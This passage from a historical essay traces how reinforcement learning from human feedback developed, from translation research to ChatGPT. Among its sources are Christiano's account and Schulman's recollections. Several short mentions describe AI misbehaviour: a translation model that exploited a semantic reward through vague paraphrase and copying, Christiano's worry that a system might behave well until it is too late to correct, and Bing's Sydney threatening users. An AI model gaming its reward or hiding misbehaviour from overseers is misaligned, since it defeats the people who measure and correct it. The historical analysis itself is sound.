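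In 2025 and 2026, many projects used GRPO or similar methods, often with models that write out their reasoning before translating. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) describes a system for legal texts that samples four translations of each sentence, as in the worked example above. Its quality reward is chrF, so an overlap score is again a training target. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) reports that this kind of training consistently outperformed supervised training on a legal translation benchmark, across model sizes and language pairs.

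Choosing the reward is still the hard part. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that a model trained to match meaning learnt to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source text. With a hybrid reward, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved their scores for both wording and meaning. Word overlap was a poor measure of good paraphrases in the 2010s, but it is apparently a useful check on a model that has learnt to exploit a semantic metric.

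*GRRM* (2026) shows that a poor choice of reward model can sharply lower translation scores. Training against one competing reward model reduced a score for translation out of English to 7.13. With the paper's own reward model, which judges candidates relative to one another, a plain translation system scored 79.35 on an English–Chinese test, and a system that reasoned before translating scored 84.36.

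Most of these results come from automatic metrics or language-model judges. When people have compared the outputs, the gains have sometimes been hard to see. In Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' blind test, readers noticed a clear improvement in only one of four languages. *DeepTrans* (2025) cites a finding that DeepSeek's reasoning model translates better than its ordinary one but scores lower on COMET, a widely used learned metric. For reasons like this, *DeepTrans* used a language model as the judge during training.

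*DeepTrans* also lists the kinds of reward developers can choose from. For reward models trained on preferences, it cites OpenAI's 2020 and 2021 papers, although researchers at Heidelberg had trained one in 2018 on comparisons of translations.

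## Whether the recipe would have been found without OpenAI

By 2020, researchers at Heidelberg had trained a translation system against a reward model, and researchers at Microsoft had suggested doing the same with a chatbot. Someone else might therefore have put the recipe together if OpenAI had not. How likely that was depends on how much of OpenAI we suppose had been missing. Without the InstructGPT paper, other laboratories would still have had the company's earlier papers on comparisons and reward models. Without the team behind those papers, they would have had GPT-3 but would have had to work out the method themselves. Without the company, large language models might also have arrived later.

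### Christiano's account

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper about Atari games and simulated robots, gave a detailed insider's history in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). It came out in January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and defends his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) against people in AI safety who thought it had done harm.

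Christiano had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to make an advanced AI system do what people want was to train it to act in ways that people rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He was more interested in the remedies, such as iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help a person with parts of a judgement that is too hard to make alone.

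These remedies also require a system to learn from expensive human judgements. According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that was impractical, as did many people in AI safety. They saw little point in discussing how the method might fail once it worked, so he set out to make it work. He was describing his own foresight six years later, but others did hold that opinion. Jaques and colleagues still wrote in July 2019 that asking people to press buttons would not scale. But the Heidelberg and Facebook groups were already working on learning from feedback in 2016, and he mentions neither in his history.

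Two details in the account show how easily the work could have gone differently. Christiano considered starting with synthetic feedback computed by a program, as Nguyen and colleagues used for translation that same year. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. In mid-2017, Christiano tried the method on text. Alec Radford, who introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that translation systems used. The prototype "didn't look promising enough to scale up".

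Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018. OpenAI published one in September 2019, after Geoffrey Irving had built a larger team and GPT-2 had appeared. This supports the view that weak starting models held the early work back, since the same company with the same motive did not succeed with text until it had a better model. But Christiano gives no results for the prototype, and the later project also had the larger team and new software for training large models.

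Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano led the team through the summarisation work of 2020. Some of the team's members began applying the method to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021. In Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview with Lowe and Long Ouyang, Ouyang begins the story of InstructGPT with the excitement about using GPT-3 when it came out. Concern about future AI systems had thus kept the research going until OpenAI had a product that needed it.

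### "Sooner or later"

In the discussion below his post, Christiano wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". Later in 2023 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". His main reason is that the idea is simple and natural. He also argues that the method becomes more commercially valuable as models improve, so companies would have had a growing incentive to develop it. He thinks John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, who turned to language models after GPT-3, would probably have arrived at this method or something equally good.

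A critic in the comments replied that the record showed the opposite, because no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own version in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. (The gap was about two and a half years, which strengthens the objection.) Anthropic had built one, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. The critic also rejected Schulman as an example, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have dropped the project if persuaded that it would speed up commercial AI. Better evidence would be a team elsewhere with no connection to Christiano.

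Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that safety researchers either gained nothing by working on the method, because companies would have developed it anyway, or gave companies a capability they would otherwise have lacked. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", as it does in most of science. An earlier start gives researchers more time to study how the method fails.

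He conceded that starting early had helped less than he had hoped. He had expected debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and related techniques to start working on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3, so safety researchers could have let others develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. This admission is more credible than his claim of inevitability, because it counts against his own decision, whereas the claim reduced his responsibility for any harm the method did. The critic also had a position to defend, having argued for two years that RLHF would help companies sell AI.

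### Whether something simpler would have done

Christiano's claim is easier to defend if the full recipe was not essential. He wrote that imitation works nearly as well, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. He thought it succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

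Comparing two of OpenAI's models gives a rough test of how much reinforcement learning mattered. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, using a reward model and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two. Another commenter had run small informal tests in which text-davinci-002 was unimpressive at dialogue and ChatGPT was clearly better. Neither comparison isolates reinforcement learning, because text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may have had different training data and ChatGPT had additional training for conversation.

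Even text-davinci-002 learnt from people's judgements of a model's outputs, though by a simpler method, much like the one He and colleagues later used for translation. If that method was the main alternative to the assistant recipe, there would still have been assistants trained on human feedback without the recipe.

The critic found a second test in Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023. It was soon insulting and threatening its users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had used supervised training on conversations without RLHF. The critic concluded that RLHF could produce a viable product and supervised training alone could not. Christiano instead thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly. Sydney often repeated itself, and he pointed out that text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, although both lacked RLHF.

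Sydney is weak evidence because the argument rests on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained it. One commenter offered a "pretty uninformed" guess that reinforcement learning may improve good answers only slightly but do more to prevent terrible ones. That would explain why companies found the method worth using even though average quality looked similar.

### How much the work sped up AI

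The critic also estimated the harm in dollars, arguing that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and that its effect was like adding $10 billion to investment in AI. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano first found the $10 billion implausible, but accepted it once the critic explained that total investment in AI, broadly defined, was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which made the increase 2 to 5 per cent.

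They still disagreed about how much later artificial general intelligence would have arrived if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, while the critic put the delay at 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano also guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent. At 0.3 per cent, four years of work would bring advanced AI forward by about four days.

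All these numbers are guesses about the effect on AI as a whole. A technique can arrive years early and still have little effect on the field, so even if Christiano's estimate is right, it doesn't show that the assistant recipe would have appeared only a few days later without him. In the podcast interview he also guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had done more harm than good by speeding up AI, though he was unsure because it had also led governments to start preparing.

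### What ChatGPT's developers remember

Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to an interview by Manke for the University of California. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2024 that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him that language models would change everything, and that he moved his team to work on them only after GPT-3. His account confirms what Christiano said about this change of direction. It doesn't show what Schulman would have done alone, because by then Christiano's colleagues had trained GPT-2 and a summariser on human comparisons.

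His account also makes ChatGPT look less inevitable than it seems in retrospect. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a project on answering questions using a web browser, while OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was on instruction-following models such as InstructGPT. When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the first versions adapted for users followed the instruction-following approach, and people "forgot about chat for a little while". OpenAI nearly overlooked the chat format that later made it famous, even though it already had the model, the method and the labellers.

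Schulman recalls that the chat format also helped labellers. The earlier task amounted to completing a text helpfully, which confused both the labellers and the model, whereas most people already had an idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. Vague instructions, which had troubled Heidelberg's students and eBay's customers, were thus still a problem at OpenAI in 2022, and the change to a chat product reduced it.

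On whether anyone could have built ChatGPT with the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to the public, Schulman said "Not exactly". He thought a developer with access to GPT-3.5 might have come fairly close, but not with only one round of training on human-written answers. People would have had to edit the model's own outputs over several rounds, which he compared to reinforcement learning. Schulman built his career on reinforcement learning, which may incline him to think it matters, but he allows more room for a substitute than Christiano's critic did.

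He has since gone further, and TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes him as saying that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. His example is nanoGPT, a compact program that one person wrote and that runs on a single machine. But nanoGPT is best known for reproducing the smallest version of GPT-2, which is far less capable than GPT-3.5. The hindsight would also have to include years of lessons about data and training, many of which researchers learnt from large and costly experiments. TeamDay concludes that the barrier was insight rather than resources, but the quotation supports only the weaker claim that better knowledge could have replaced some of the resources.

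### What the translation researchers wrote at the time

Schulman and Christiano were looking back on a success. The review that Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and Carolin Lawrence published in 2020 has the advantage that they wrote it without knowing the outcome. By then, only Riezler was still at Heidelberg. Kreutzer had moved to Google and Lawrence to the Japanese company NEC.

They describe records of user interactions as "gold mines" and consider it unrealistic to expect a user to judge more than one output for the same input, so comparisons had little place in the setting they cared about. They complain of "blanket statements" about the advantages of comparisons, and write that the OpenAI papers had "advertised" learning from comparisons although "the reliability of the signal has not been evaluated".

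That was not quite fair, because OpenAI's two papers on text had both reported how often labellers agreed with the researchers, though neither had tested comparisons against ratings as Heidelberg had. The review also lists the 2017 paper on games and robots as work on summarisation, which suggests limited familiarity with OpenAI's research.

Yet their recommendation is very similar to what OpenAI was doing. They write that a promising approach is to train a reward estimator on human feedback first and then use it to provide "unlimited learned feedback" on outputs that nobody has judged. Those are the second and third steps of the assistant recipe. They saw this as a way to improve particular systems, such as a translator or a customer-service chatbot, using the feedback those systems already collected.

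The review is good evidence of what they assumed in 2020, but it can't explain why their work did not lead to a general assistant, because nobody was asking that yet. The same is true of the papers by Khanh Nguyen and Hal Daumé on translation, and by Natasha Jaques and Facebook's Jason Weston on dialogue. These papers record what the researchers were trying to do at the time, so they are less likely than Schulman's memories to be distorted by hindsight, but we have to infer why the researchers didn't pursue a general assistant.

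OpenAI's papers acknowledge this work only briefly. The InstructGPT paper mentions it in one sentence, next to studies of semantic parsing and story generation, and the 2020 summarisation paper contains much the same list. The recollections leave it out, including the debt to Jaques for the KL penalty. Christiano's history begins with his own 2015 post, and when Schulman lists earlier work on chat, he names only Google's Meena and LaMDA. The 2023 survey of feedback learning covers the older research at much greater length. On their own, the recollections make OpenAI's line of work seem more self-contained than its papers do.

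### Other laboratories in 2021 and 2022

The critic's test was whether a team with no connection to Christiano had built the same thing. DeepMind came close with GopherCite, which answered questions with supporting quotations, and Sparrow, a conversational assistant. Anthropic and Google also trained large models on people's judgements in this period.

| Published | System | Use of human judgements | Connection to OpenAI's early work |
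|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Anthropic's first assistant experiments | Reward models, but no reinforcement learning yet | Founders included two authors of the 2017 paper |
| January 2022 | Google's LaMDA | Labels used to filter and rank replies | None obvious |
| March 2022 | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Full recipe | – |
| March 2022 | DeepMind's GopherCite | Reward model and reinforcement learning | DeepMind co-wrote the 2017 paper and had hired Irving |
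| April 2022 | Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant | Reward model and reinforcement learning | As above |
| September 2022 | DeepMind's Sparrow | Reward models and reinforcement learning | As for GopherCite |

Given these dates, others would almost certainly have produced something like the recipe without the InstructGPT paper. DeepMind published GopherCite in the same month, so it must have been developing the system in parallel, and Anthropic followed a few weeks later. The critic was therefore wrong to say that Anthropic was the only other developer to have built such a system.

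They are much weaker evidence that the recipe would have appeared without the team that Christiano and Irving led. Every system in the table that used reinforcement learning came from a laboratory with people from the 2017 project or its successors. Google, the one case without an obvious connection, took a different approach with LaMDA, a model with up to 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers judged LaMDA's replies for safety and quality, and Google used those judgements to teach the model to score its own candidate replies, discard unsafe ones and show the best of the rest. Kreutzer was working at Google by then and had recommended training against a learned reward, but LaMDA was not trained that way.

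The older research better supports Christiano. Two groups outside OpenAI combined a reward model with reinforcement learning. The Heidelberg group did so in 2018, using a formula from the 2017 paper, and Böhm and colleagues did so in September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first paper on text. Since several groups reached the same combination within two years, it is unlikely to have depended on any one of them. But by 2022 neither outside group had applied it to a large model that could handle many kinds of request.

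It therefore seems very likely that someone would have found the recipe without OpenAI's feedback team, but probably a year or more later. The length of the delay is a guess, and it would have been longer if GPT-3 had not existed either. In the meantime, companies would probably have released assistants that imitated highly rated answers or, like LaMDA, ranked their own replies before showing one.
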